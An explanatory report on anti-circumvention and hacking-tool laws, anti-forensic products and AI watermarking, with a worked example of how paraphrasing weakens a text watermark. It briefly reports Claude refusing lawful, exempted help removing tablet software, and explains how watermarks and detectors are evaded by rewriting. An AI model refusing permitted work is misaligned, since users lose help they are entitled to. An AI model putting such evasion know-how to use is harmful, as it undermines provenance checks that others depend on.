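The best-documented case of a chilling effect concerns a paper about watermarks. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to break several technologies it was considering for protecting music. Most were watermarks hidden in the sound, which, unlike AI watermarks, were meant to help control copying. According to Slashdot, entrants had to keep their results secret to claim the cash prize. A team led by Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten defeated the watermarks and turned down the money so that it could publish.

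A workshop on information hiding accepted the team's paper after peer review. On April 9, 2001, about two weeks before the workshop, Felten received a letter from Matthew Oppenheim, an RIAA executive and SDMI's secretary. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, acknowledged that the team seemed to want to keep SDMI from adopting a flawed system. But one of the watermarks, made by Verance, was already in commercial use, and the paper might help people remove it. Oppenheim argued that the contest's rules permitted attacks on the sample files but not publication, and that the team could face "enforcement actions" under the DMCA if it published. He asked the researchers to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed.

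Oppenheim also sent the letter to Princeton's general counsel, Felten's head of department, the workshop's programme chair and the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the chair worked. On April 26 Felten told the workshop that the team would not present the paper. Felten (2001) explained that litigation is expensive and uncertain "regardless of the merits of the other side's case", and that the authors did not want to expose their employers or the workshop's organisers to a lawsuit. The same day, SDMI denied that it had ever intended to sue, according to Salon (2001).

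In June the researchers and USENIX, the association that runs a leading security conference, asked a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. The industry promised not to sue over a presentation at the conference, and the paper came out there in August, nearly four months late. The Department of Justice argued that the threat was not credible and that the DMCA does not apply to scientists who study access controls. The court dismissed the case in November. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the team trusted the assurances and decided not to appeal. Those assurances protected the team, but the next researcher to receive such a letter would have no court ruling to rely on.

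The threat was also based on the contest's agreement, so the DMCA was not the only reason for the delay. Other experts said the law itself deterred them. EFF, which represented the researchers, collected sworn statements for the case and summarises them in *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson had found severe flaws in HDCP, Intel's system for protecting the signal between a computer and its screen, but would not publish the details because he feared arrest if he visited the United States. Alan Cox, a British programmer, was unwilling to help organise a USENIX conference for a similar reason. Other researchers still published an attack on HDCP later in 2001, and its master key appeared online in 2010.

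### An arrest and two lawsuits between competitors

Foreign programmers had good reason to worry. In July 2001, FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas, where he had just spoken at a hacker conference about the weaknesses of e-books. He had worked on a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe's e-books. The program was legal in Russia, and ElcomSoft, a Moscow company, sold it online. Adobe withdrew its support for the prosecution after protests, but Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail and could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to drop the charges in return for his testimony in the case against ElcomSoft.

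In December 2002, a jury acquitted ElcomSoft, which had openly sold a circumvention tool to Americans. The judge had instructed the jurors that they could convict only if the company meant to break the law, and they were not convinced that it did. Even so, foreign researchers had already learned from the prosecution that a trip to an American conference could end in jail.

Manufacturers of ordinary goods soon used section 1201 against makers of compatible products. Lexmark sued Static Control, whose chips let other companies' toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, sued a company that sold compatible remote controls. Neither defendant had anything to do with film or music piracy. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* discusses the argument that such suits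 serve to shut out competitors.

Both manufacturers lost on appeal in 2004. In the Lexmark case, the court reasoned that anyone who bought a printer could read its software directly from its memory, so the check on cartridges did not control access to the software. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with an open front door. In the Chamberlain case, a different appeal court held that the ban applied only if the circumvention was connected to copyright infringement. Not every court has followed that ruling, so the defence is available only in some parts of the country. Static Control won only after a lower court had stopped sales of its chips in early 2003.

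In a study of court opinions on section 1201, Asay (2024) found that software was the most common subject, although the law's early supporters had expected to use it mainly against piracy. Films came a distant second, and music appeared in only a couple of opinions.

### How common is the chilling effect?

Interviews suggest that researchers still change their plans because of legal risk. *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with 36 researchers in Britain and the United States, who described 130 projects and incidents over three decades, and with eight lawyers and other professionals who advise researchers. A summary of the results, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), reports that some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects. Others found security flaws and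 kept them secret. One of them turned down a large sum that a stranger offered in exchange for the flaws and a promise of silence.

Only some of this is due to section 1201. Participants mentioned contract law most often, because companies' terms of service may forbid outsiders to test a product. American anti-hacking law came second and the DMCA third. The study recruited people who had experienced legal risk, so it cannot show what share of all researchers the law deters. Earlier interviews with 20 security researchers also identified the DMCA and anti-hacking law as sources of risk, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*.

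Lawsuits against researchers seem to be rare. Park and Albert note that companies often decide against suing because of the cost and reputational damage, and that criminal cases under section 1201 have generally targeted commercial sellers. But universities and other employers tend to avoid legal risk even when the research is probably lawful. One lawyer told Pisaniello and colleagues that companies often drop a threat as soon as a lawyer replies for the researcher. A researcher without a lawyer may never learn that the company wouldn't have sued.

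Toolmakers face more legal risk than people who only publish findings. Park and Albert think general tools such as screwdrivers and debuggers are legally safe, but specialised security-testing software may not be. Apple brought a claim under the supply bans against Corellium, whose software creates a virtual iPhone that researchers can examine. The companies settled before the court decided that claim, so other makers of such tools still do not know whether the bans cover their products.

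### Exemptions for people but not for tools

Congress wrote permanent exemptions into the statute for some encryption research and security testing, but they are narrow. Security testers need the permission of the computer's owner or operator. Encryption researchers must at least try in good faith to get the copyright owner's permission, and a court may consider whether they have suitable training or employment. According to Park and Albert, nobody has ever successfully used one of the permanent exemptions as a defence in court.

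People seeking a temporary exemption in the three-yearly review must show that the use ban is hampering, or will probably hamper, lawful uses of a particular class of works. The head of the Copyright Office hears both sides and advises the Librarian of Congress, who nearly always follows the advice. One exemption allows good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices without the manufacturer's permission. Researchers must work in conditions designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make such devices or their users safer.

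The exemption review is slow and laborious. The latest one ran from June 2023 to October 2024. Weinberg counted 96 participants, who submitted more than 1,000 pages of documents and took part in three days of hearings. Charities, academics and law school clinics did most of the work of seeking exemptions, without pay. Exemptions lapse after three years unless someone applies to renew them. In the 2024 round, the Copyright Office supported renewing 38 of the 39 existing exemptions, and the other failed only because nobody had applied to renew it.

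The review also cannot legalise a tool. The statute lets the Librarian lift only the ban on use, and an exemption is no defence against the bans on supply. There is some logic to this, since a program sold to a film teacher works just as well for a pirate, but the teacher may lack the skill to write one. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes this as a significant problem for researchers too, because they are allowed to circumvent a lock but not to share the software that does it. Many people with an exemption probably depend on illegally supplied tools.

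A petition in the 2024 round, mentioned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), sought permission for researchers to get past protective measures to study bias in generative AI systems. The Librarian refused it in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office did not dispute the value of the research, but it concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, including the power to close accounts. An exemption from section 1201 would not have changed that. This is consistent with the interviews, in which researchers worried more about contracts than about the DMCA. The refusal also left people who test AI systems without an explicit safe harbour.

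### Why rights holders defend the law

Rights holders argue that they could not safely release their work digitally unless the law protected the locks on it. A company that pays for a licence to make DVD players would also struggle against competitors that broke the encryption. The Copyright Office largely accepted this view in a 2017 study of section 1201. It recommended keeping the law's basic structure but with broader permanent exemptions, including for security research.

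A lock can be useful to a film studio even if experts can break it, as long as most customers don't bother, so the survival of DeCSS and youtube-dl does not refute this argument. The law took products like RealDVD off the shelves, which left ordinary customers to buy another copy or look for free software of uncertain safety. That may have protected many sales, but the cases provide no estimate of how many.

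The supply bans have also become more useful to rights holders since the Supreme Court's Cox decision in March 2026. Complete Music Update (2026) points out that sites for saving audio from YouTube have lawful uses, such as saving one's own recordings, so it could be hard to hold them responsible for customers' infringement. A section 1201 claim depends on what the tool does to the copy protection, so customers' behaviour matters much less.

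### The new lawsuits over AI training data

Since 2025, the main new targets of section 1201 have been AI companies and the firms that collect data for them. Authors Alliance explains that courts may rule that training an AI model on copyrighted work is fair use. Copyright owners have therefore turned to this law, hoping for a claim that would survive such a ruling.

Several record companies are suing Suno, whose AI generates music. Suno disclosed that it had downloaded recordings from YouTube with youtube-dl and a related program. The companies asked to add a claim that this circumvented YouTube's "rolling cipher", a regularly changing code that encrypts the addresses of its media files. Suno replied that anyone can play the songs on YouTube for free, so the cipher can only be a copy control, which section 1201 allows people to circumvent. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs'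 First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, let the record companies add the claim in August, reasoning that a free service can still control access if everyone has to use the authorised player. The ruling left open how the downloading programs work and whether they circumvent anything, nearly six years after GitHub had to decide whether to host youtube-dl.

Other judges allowed similar claims about YouTube in January and April 2026, according to Chambers. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law*, objects that such rulings give the DMCA too much control over material anyone can view. But in December 2025, according to Barry Sookman (2025), a New York judge ruled that OpenAI had not circumvented anything by ignoring robots.txt, a file websites use to ask automated programs to stay away, which does not block them.

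A suit by Reddit tests the use ban and a supply ban together. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that SerpApi sells a tool for collecting Google's search results, and that Perplexity, an AI search company, allegedly used it to obtain Reddit posts. Google tries to block automated visitors, and Reddit alleges that SerpApi's tool gets through by imitating human ones. The court let Reddit pursue Perplexity for using the tool and SerpApi for supplying it. It compared Google's system to a door that opens only for residents whose faces it recognises. It also accepted that Reddit might have lost money, because Perplexity had less reason to buy a licence when it could use SerpApi. A judge dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi in July 2026 but allowed Google to try again, according to Techdirt.

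Reddit's theory could affect others besides AI companies. Writing for EFF, Stoltz (2026) argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that the suit threatens the work of researchers and journalists, who also need automated tools to study what people post online. EFF has long opposed section 1201, but its prediction is plausible because a system that blocks all automated visitors blocks a university's program as well as Perplexity's.

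AI is weakening bans on supplying circumvention tools. Until recently, most people could modify a locked device only if an expert had packaged the method into a tool, so removing the tool stopped them. Mandel and colleagues report that general-purpose AI agents can now match or outperform specialised circumvention tools for many uses. These agents are legal to distribute and often cost $20 a month or less. On a test of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the tasks. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program.

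AI companies train their models to refuse some of these requests, but refusals can also block lawful uses. Mandel and colleagues describe Eric Pardee, who spent months trying to remove unwanted software from an Amazon tablet Pardee owned. A current exemption allows this. Anthropic's Claude refused to keep helping, so Pardee switched to Chinese models that anyone can download and finished the job with them.

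## What happened when hacking tools and anti-forensic products were banned?

A hacking tool is a program for breaking into computers or disrupting them, such as a password cracker. Anti-forensic products hide or destroy digital evidence, ranging from free programs that wipe a disk to modified phones that cost thousands of dollars a year. Many countries make it a crime to supply hacking tools, while American law allows the sale of wiping software but punishes people who use it to destroy evidence. The best-known suppliers who went to prison knew they were serving criminals. Some security researchers took down their work because they could not tell whether a law covered it.

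### What a supplier has to know or intend

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, its rule on tools, sets a test based on both the tool's primary purpose and the supplier's intent. Britain and Germany changed both parts of that test when they wrote their own versions.

| Law | Tools covered | Supplier's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 (2001) | Those designed or adapted primarily for a computer crime | Intends the tool for such a crime |
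| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A (passed in 2006) | Any "article", including programs and data | Intends it for an offence, or believes that an offence is a likely use |
| German criminal code, section 202c (2007) | Programs whose purpose is a computer crime | Expects a crime and accepts it |

The British version is the broadest. The statute, *Computer misuse offences*, makes it a crime to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for an offence, with no primary-purpose test. Anyone who posts a popular password cracker online can be fairly sure that at least one of the thousands who download it will use it to break the law. The section does not specify whether "likely" refers to each copy or to all copies together.

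Security companies lobbied against this wording, and the government responded with guidelines for prosecutors, according to Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008). Under the guidelines, prosecutors should consider whether a tool has a wide legitimate market and how carefully the supplier chose who received it. A supplier who sends a tool to a vetted list of professionals is in a better position than one who posts it openly. The guidelines restore something like a primary-purpose test, but prosecutors can revise them without Parliament's approval.

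Parliament widened section 3A in 2015 to cover people who obtain a tool for their own crimes, as well as those who pass it on. The official notes on that change, *Section 42*, quote the EU directive behind it, which calls for punishing suppliers only if they intend the tool for an offence. Britain kept its lower standard for suppliers, which requires belief rather than intent.

### Germany's scare and the ruling of 2009

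Section 202c took effect in August 2007, and some developers reacted before it was clear how prosecutors would interpret it. Michael Rossberg, who led work on KisMAC, a free program for finding and testing wireless networks, left the project in July and handed it to a colleague. Phenoelit, a hacker group known for its list of manufacturers' default passwords, closed its German website and moved to an American address. The security researcher Stefan Esser took down code that demonstrated flaws in PHP, a programming language used for much of the web. These withdrawals are good evidence of a chilling effect, but there were only a handful, and KisMAC and the password list stayed online.

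Those who stayed in Germany looked for ways to limit their risk. In a talk, the consultant Wegener (2008) advised system administrators not to panic, to define every security test clearly, and not to advertise anything as a break-in tool. Wegener could not say whether it was safe to pass a tool to strangers, as anyone who publishes free software does.

Journalists tried to provoke a test case. The website TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against the government's information security office for helping people obtain a password cracker, and the editor of the magazine iX reported himself for publishing a disc of security tools. Prosecutors declined to pursue either case.

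*BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), a decision of Germany's Constitutional Court, dealt with complaints from three people who feared prosecution. One managed a company that broke into clients' networks, with their consent, to find weaknesses. Another was a Berlin professor who gave students programs such as nmap, which lists the machines and services on a network. He knew that a few students had misused the programs. The third simply used Linux, a free operating system, with nmap installed.

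The court rejected all three complaints as inadmissible because section 202c did not cover what these people were doing. The section applies to programs whose purpose is crime, and the court held that being suitable for crime, even especially suitable, does not give a program that purpose. It noted that when lawmakers mean suitability, they say so, as in German counterfeiting law. A program falls under section 202c only if its developer, or someone who modified it, meant it for crime. That intention must also be outwardly visible, either in the program itself or in marketing plainly aimed at illegal use. The court held that reading the section to cover dual-use tools in general, as some legal scholars had, would violate the constitution, which forbids judges to stretch a criminal law beyond its wording.

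The professor and the Linux user had shown only that their programs could be misused, so neither was at risk of prosecution. The manager's case was harder because his company also collected real malware from anonymous hacker forums. The court accepted that criminals had probably written this malware to commit crimes. But testing a network with its owner's consent is not a crime, so a company may obtain malware for that purpose even if it suspects that the forum's other visitors have criminal aims.

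The complainants lost the case but got most of what they wanted. The ruling is less helpful to someone who publishes working attack code for anyone to download. Most German scholars think a supplier is guilty if he expects a crime and accepts it in order to reach his own goal, and the court assumed this view without deciding whether it was correct. It also left lower courts to decide what counts as a visible criminal intention.

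The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that the ban would not noticeably reduce criminals' access to malware, because they could download it from abroad. The court did not have to decide whether that was true, but it seems very likely, given how easily Phenoelit moved its own site out of the country.

Some of the fear remained after the ruling. Korolkova (2009), who worked for ElcomSoft, the company acquitted in the American e-book case, welcomed the decision. She wrote in *Password Recovery Tools Are Legal In Germany* that visitors to German trade fairs always asked whether the company's products were legal. In January 2013, a draft text for a parliamentary inquiry in the Bundestag (2013) still described uncertainty in security companies and universities, and recommended that the government study the law's effects and clarify it if necessary.

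### The sellers who went to prison

Germany's annual police reports on cybercrime have generally combined section 202c with the hacking offences, so the totals do not show how often police investigate someone over a tool alone. British prosecutors brought only a few dozen cases a year under the whole Computer Misuse Act in the late 2010s, and tool offences can account for only some of those.

Two British cases show more clearly how section 3A is useful. Adam Mudd wrote Titanium Stresser, a service that knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and rented it to customers who carried out about 1.7 million attacks. A court sent him to a young offender institution in 2017. Goncalo Esteves sold Cryptex, software that hid malware from antivirus programs, and ran reFUD.me, a website where customers could check whether those programs would recognise their malware. He pleaded guilty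 to two section 3A offences and money laundering, and received two years in prison in 2018.

Esteves's business closely resembled a humaniser that scans an essay with AI-text detectors and rewrites it until it passes, but his customers were hiding malware, which people rarely have a good reason to do. Neither his case nor Mudd's depended on the broad wording of section 3A, because both men were plainly selling to people who meant to commit crimes. The Convention's narrower test would probably have covered them too.

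The trade continued after Esteves's conviction. In May 2025, American and Dutch authorities shut down AVCheck, one of the largest services of the same kind as reFUD.me, along with sites that sold disguising software. AVCheck's size suggests that the conviction did little to reduce demand, though some customers may have given up in the meantime.

### Britain's unfinished reform

To reassure researchers, prosecutors published a list in 2020 of public-interest factors to weigh before charging anyone under the Act. CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020) complained that researchers could not rely on it. CyberUp is an industry campaign for a statutory defence, which would let researchers win in court by showing that their work was legitimate. In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, one researcher described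 accessing a criminal's network during an investigation and then raising concerns with a senior police officer, who said not to worry. Informal reassurance of this kind is not enough for an insurer or a cautious employer.

The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence on December 3, 2025, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause requiring the government to review the need for one within a year, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The King's Speech of May 13 included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in a planned National Security Bill. Peers were still pressing for the change when the House of Lords later debated a separate cybersecurity bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*.

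People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a suspected flaw, before confirming it was real. They would also need British nationality and an accreditation that about 300 people hold, roughly 0.4% of the country's security workforce. Officials reportedly fear that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France and the United States have less restrictive laws and report no trouble convicting hackers. They also say some British companies already route sensitive research through other countries.

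A defence for scanning would do little for toolmakers. Even the wording proposed in the CyberUp Campaign's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) amends the offences of unauthorised access and interference but not section 3A, so a developer who publishes a security tool in Britain would still depend on a prosecutor's judgement.

### Export controls on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software", after activists and journalists found that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or alter data,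 or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

Members put the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software on the control list, as well as the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. They meant to cover a spyware company's control panel without covering ordinary malware samples. But "technology" includes technical knowledge, and a researcher who explains to a colleague abroad how to exploit a flaw is sharing the same knowledge that a spyware company needs. The definition of intrusion software describes how the software works but not its purpose, so it offered no obvious way to distinguish security research from spyware development.

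The EU adopted the controls at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version, which would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The proposal drew more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to keep discussing flaws with researchers and its own staff abroad. A licence can take weeks, which is often longer than a software company has to fix a flaw. The department withdrew the proposal that summer and promised to rewrite it.

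By then researchers in other countries were already holding back. Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, left some attack code out of his dissertation, partly because of the controls. In September 2015, HP pulled out of Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers show how to break into phones and the organisers report the flaws to the manufacturers. HP blamed the difficulty of getting licences for discoveries made on the spot. The contest returned to Tokyo a year later under another sponsor.

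The American government renegotiated the text with the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the control on software that operates intrusion software, so that it covers only software for "command and control" of intrusion software. The United States adopted the controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed on them. Researchers could accept this version, which has a licence exception that covers most security work but not most sales to governments of concern.

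The controls let governments stop spyware companies when they chose to. Italy granted the spyware maker Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it the next year, after an embarrassing leak of the company's files. German prosecutors went further in 2023, charging four former executives of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The group had filed for insolvency the year before, after investigators moved to seize its assets.

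### Destroying evidence with legal software

American law takes the opposite approach to programs that erase data. Section 1519 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, makes it a crime to alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The section also covers acts in contemplation of an investigation that has not begun. It applies whether the person uses a shredder, a specialised wiping program or the delete key.

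Disk-wiping software would be hard to ban because it has lawful uses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publishes instructions for wiping disks, and federal rules require businesses to destroy certain consumer records when they dispose of them. The same program can permanently erase a customer's credit report or a fraudster's accounts, and nothing in the software shows which it is erasing.

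David Kernell tried to destroy evidence mostly with ordinary tools that a ban on supplying wiping software would not have covered. In 2008, Kernell, a student in Tennessee, broke into the email account of Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for vice-president. Afterwards he cleared his browser's stored files, uninstalled another browser, deleted pictures and ran a program that tidies a hard disk. A jury convicted him under section 1519. He argued on appeal that the law was too vague to apply to someone who did not know of any investigation, but the court upheld his conviction in 2012. He had written online that he was worried about the FBI, which made his intention easy to prove.

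A use ban like this can still reach too far. Khairullozhon Matanov, a taxi driver who knew the Boston Marathon bombers, deleted files and browsing history in the days after the 2013 attack. Prosecutors never accused him of taking part in the bombing. He pleaded guilty to obstruction and to lying to investigators, and was sentenced to 30 months in prison. Civil liberties groups objected that millions of people clear their browsing history every day. Prosecutors do have to prove intent, but a defendant who faces up to 20 years in prison may plead guilty without making them prove it.

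Convictions also come disproportionately from people who erase data badly. Wiping often leaves signs, such as a log entry or a disk full of random data where documents should be, and investigators can use these as evidence of guilt. Someone who destroys a record without leaving a sign never appears in court reports, so Kernell's conviction does not show that section 1519 deters skilled offenders.

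### Phones sold to criminals

Encryption and anonymous communication hide information rather than destroy it. In drafting the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe treated them as legitimate ways to protect privacy in principle, though states may punish certain abuses. Police in several countries have nonetheless shut down companies that sold encrypted phones, usually because of who their customers were.

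Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, removed the cameras and microphones from BlackBerry phones, installed encrypted messaging and charged $2,000 or more for six months of service. Undercover officers posing as drug traffickers asked its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, whether the phones suited their trade, and he said the company had made them for that too. The company would also remotely wipe phones that police had seized. The FBI arrested Ramos in Washington State in 2018. He pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to nine years. Prosecutors could convict him without a law against encrypted phones because he had knowingly helped drug traffickers and obstructed the police.

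European police concentrated on customers. In 2020 French investigators installed software on phones made by EncroChat, which had about 60,000 users, and read their messages for more than two months. By June 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests and nearly €900 million in seized or frozen assets. Police in Belgium, France and the Netherlands also read messages on Sky ECC, a larger network run by a Canadian company, and raided its users in March 2021. American prosecutors charged the company's chief executive, Jean-François Eap, who denied wrongdoing and said the company existed to protect privacy.

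These operations caught far more criminals than any tool ban, but police had to read the messages of entire networks to do it. French police invited law-abiding EncroChat customers to request that their data be deleted. Defence lawyers across Europe argued that police should not have read anyone's messages without suspecting that person individually, and courts spent years deciding when they could accept the evidence.

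Many customers moved to another service, and the FBI has unusually direct evidence of this from ANOM, an encrypted phone. After closing Phantom Secure, the FBI recruited the developer who was building ANOM and secretly received a copy of every message. According to an FBI affidavit, ANOM grew from about 3,000 active users when police closed Sky ECC in March 2021 to roughly 9,000 within about three months. Police made more than 800 arrests that June. Other customers moved to various smaller services, including Ghost and Matrix, which police closed in 2024. Europol has said that criminals now use a more fragmented mix of services, including custom-built ones, which makes investigation harder.

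A 2022 New South Wales law also made it an offence to possess a "dedicated encrypted criminal communication device" to commit or facilitate serious crime, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison. Courts can prohibit particular people from having such a device, and police can then search those people for one. The definition covers phones specially equipped to help suspected criminals avoid detection. It excludes a phone if a reasonable person would think its security features mainly served some other purpose.

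The exclusion is a primary-purpose test, and the need to prove a link to serious crime further protects privacy-minded users. But that requirement also limits how much the offence adds, since police who can prove the link may already have enough for a conspiracy charge. The prohibition orders are probably more useful, because once a court has made one, police only have to find the phone. Britain's planned legislation also targets individuals, with orders that control cybercriminals' behaviour and powers to search people suspected of hiding evidence for someone else (Rowe, 2026, *Cyber law update in King's Speech 2026*).

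### Suspicion without a ban

Users of ordinary secure phones have come under suspicion even where no law forbids the phones. GrapheneOS is a free, more secure version of Android that runs on Google's Pixel phones. In 2025 a senior drugs officer in Catalonia told reporters that police there suspected a drug dealer whenever they saw a Pixel. That November, after French newspapers described GrapheneOS as a favourite of traffickers, a French cybercrime prosecutor said that the authorities could pursue its developers if they were found to have links to organised crime and refused to cooperate. Although France had not charged anyone, the project moved its servers out of the country and advised its contributors not to travel there. A few public remarks had much the same effect on GrapheneOS as section 202c had on KisMAC.

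The prosecutions of Ramos and Esteves probably caught criminals with the least harm to others. The evidence against them came from their dealings with customers, so a company selling similar technology to banks or journalists could avoid prosecution by refusing to help criminals. Section 1519 also does comparatively little harm because it doesn't restrict the software itself, although Matanov's case shows the danger of long maximum sentences. Section 3A, section 202c and the first Wassenaar text frightened honest people because their wording didn't make clear whether a tool's capabilities alone could make it illegal. Germany's court removed much of the risk to honest people without making it noticeably harder to convict a seller like Esteves.

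Prosecuting knowing sellers takes long investigations and a defendant whom police can reach. Ramos made himself easier to reach by travelling to the United States. Prosecution also works poorly against free software, because its developers have no customers for an undercover officer to impersonate and may never learn who uses their work.

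## How well do AI watermarks resist removal, and does removal leave traces?

AI companies mark their systems' output with visible labels, provenance metadata and statistical watermarks. People often destroy metadata without noticing, and a thorough rewrite usually removes a text watermark. Image watermarks hold up better in everyday use, but researchers have built programs that remove them. In tests, those programs nearly always left their own traces in the image, which could help a regulator or a website catch people who use such programs. The tests did not cover text.

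### Labels, metadata and watermarks in everyday use

A visible label is a notice or logo, such as the words "made with AI" in the corner of a picture. It survives a screenshot of the whole picture, but anyone can crop it out.

Provenance metadata, such as the signed note that Anthropic attaches to Claude's images, is stored in the image file but separately from the picture itself. Any program that supports C2PA can use the signature to check that the note is genuine. If the note is missing, the program has nothing to check, and the picture looks the same. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that screenshots, format conversion and re-saving can strip the note.

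A statistical watermark is part of the content. In an image, it consists of changes too small to see. In a text, it lies in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, that many image watermark designs withstand basic distortions but fail against deliberate attacks.

| Mark | Screenshot | Conversion or re-saving | Heavy editing or rewriting |
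|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Keeps it if the label is in the frame | Keeps it | Often removes it |
| Provenance metadata | Removes it | Often removes it | Depends on the software |
| Image watermark | Usually keeps it | Usually keeps it | May remove it |
| Text watermark | Keeps it, since the words stay the same | Keeps it | Weakens or removes it |

A missing mark is poor evidence that anyone removed one on purpose. Someone may have lost it by taking a screenshot, or the AI system may never have marked the file.

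### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Watermarking changes how the software settles each choice:

1. The model gives every possible next word a probability. In Anthropic's example, a sentence that starts "The weather today was cold and" might well continue with "overcast" or "grey", but hardly with "sugary".
2. The software combines a secret key with the few words just before the gap to produce a number that looks random.
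3. That number, in place of an ordinary random one, settles which of the likely words comes next.
4. Later, someone who has the key repeats the calculation along the whole text and checks whether the words fit the key better than chance would allow.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's third step as a knockout tournament. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate word in each round. For a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. It pairs them off, and the word with the higher score for that round goes through, with ties settled at random. The winner goes into the text. To test a text,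 the detector averages its words' scores over all the rounds, and this average should be higher for watermarked text than for other text.

The scores change with the preceding words, so the method doesn't favour "grey" over "overcast" in general. DeepMind used it on some of Gemini's responses, in an experiment covering nearly 20 million, and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

A word can carry the watermark only if Claude could have chosen a different one. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so that word carries no mark. Factual passages and computer code leave fewer choices than an essay does. If someone asks Claude only to correct the grammar of their own essay, the mark can be only in the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude supplies every word.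 A positive result therefore doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text, translated it or heavily edited it.

### Why longer texts are easier to test

The arithmetic is simpler in an older scheme, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed. Claude's watermark works differently, so the following is only a teaching example. The software sorts the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words and nudges the model towards the green ones. The detector counts the green words and calculates

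z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of words in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. The top line is the surplus of green words, and the bottom line is the typical size of a surplus that arises by luck.

Suppose half of all words are green (γ = 0.5) and a text has 200 words. A person unaware of the scheme would use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the text has 130, the surplus is 30 and z is 4.2. By chance, z exceeds 4 only about 3 times in 100,000, so a university that tested a million human-written essays at a threshold of 4 would expect about 30 false alarms. The 0.5% limit that Jabarian and Imas treat as stringent for AI-text detectors would allow 5,000 false alarms.

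If a student replaces half of the 200 words with unmarked ones, the 100 original words include about 65 green ones and the 100 new words include about 50. The expected total of 115 gives a z of 2.1, so the text passes as human. But the surplus of green words grows in proportion to the length of the text, while typical chance variation grows only with its square root. In an 800-word text edited the same way, the expected surplus is 60 and the typical variation is 14, so z is back to 4.2. When editing halves the strength of the mark, the detector therefore needs four times as much text to reach the same z.

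The example makes detection look easier than it is because each word has a fixed colour. In the real scheme's basic version, a word's colour depends on the word before it, so replacing one word can change the test result for both that word and the next. If the student replaced half of the words at random, only about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs would remain intact, and the detector would need 3,200 words. Real edits tend to be clustered and leave whole phrases intact, which makes detection easier.

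### What happens when someone rewrites the text

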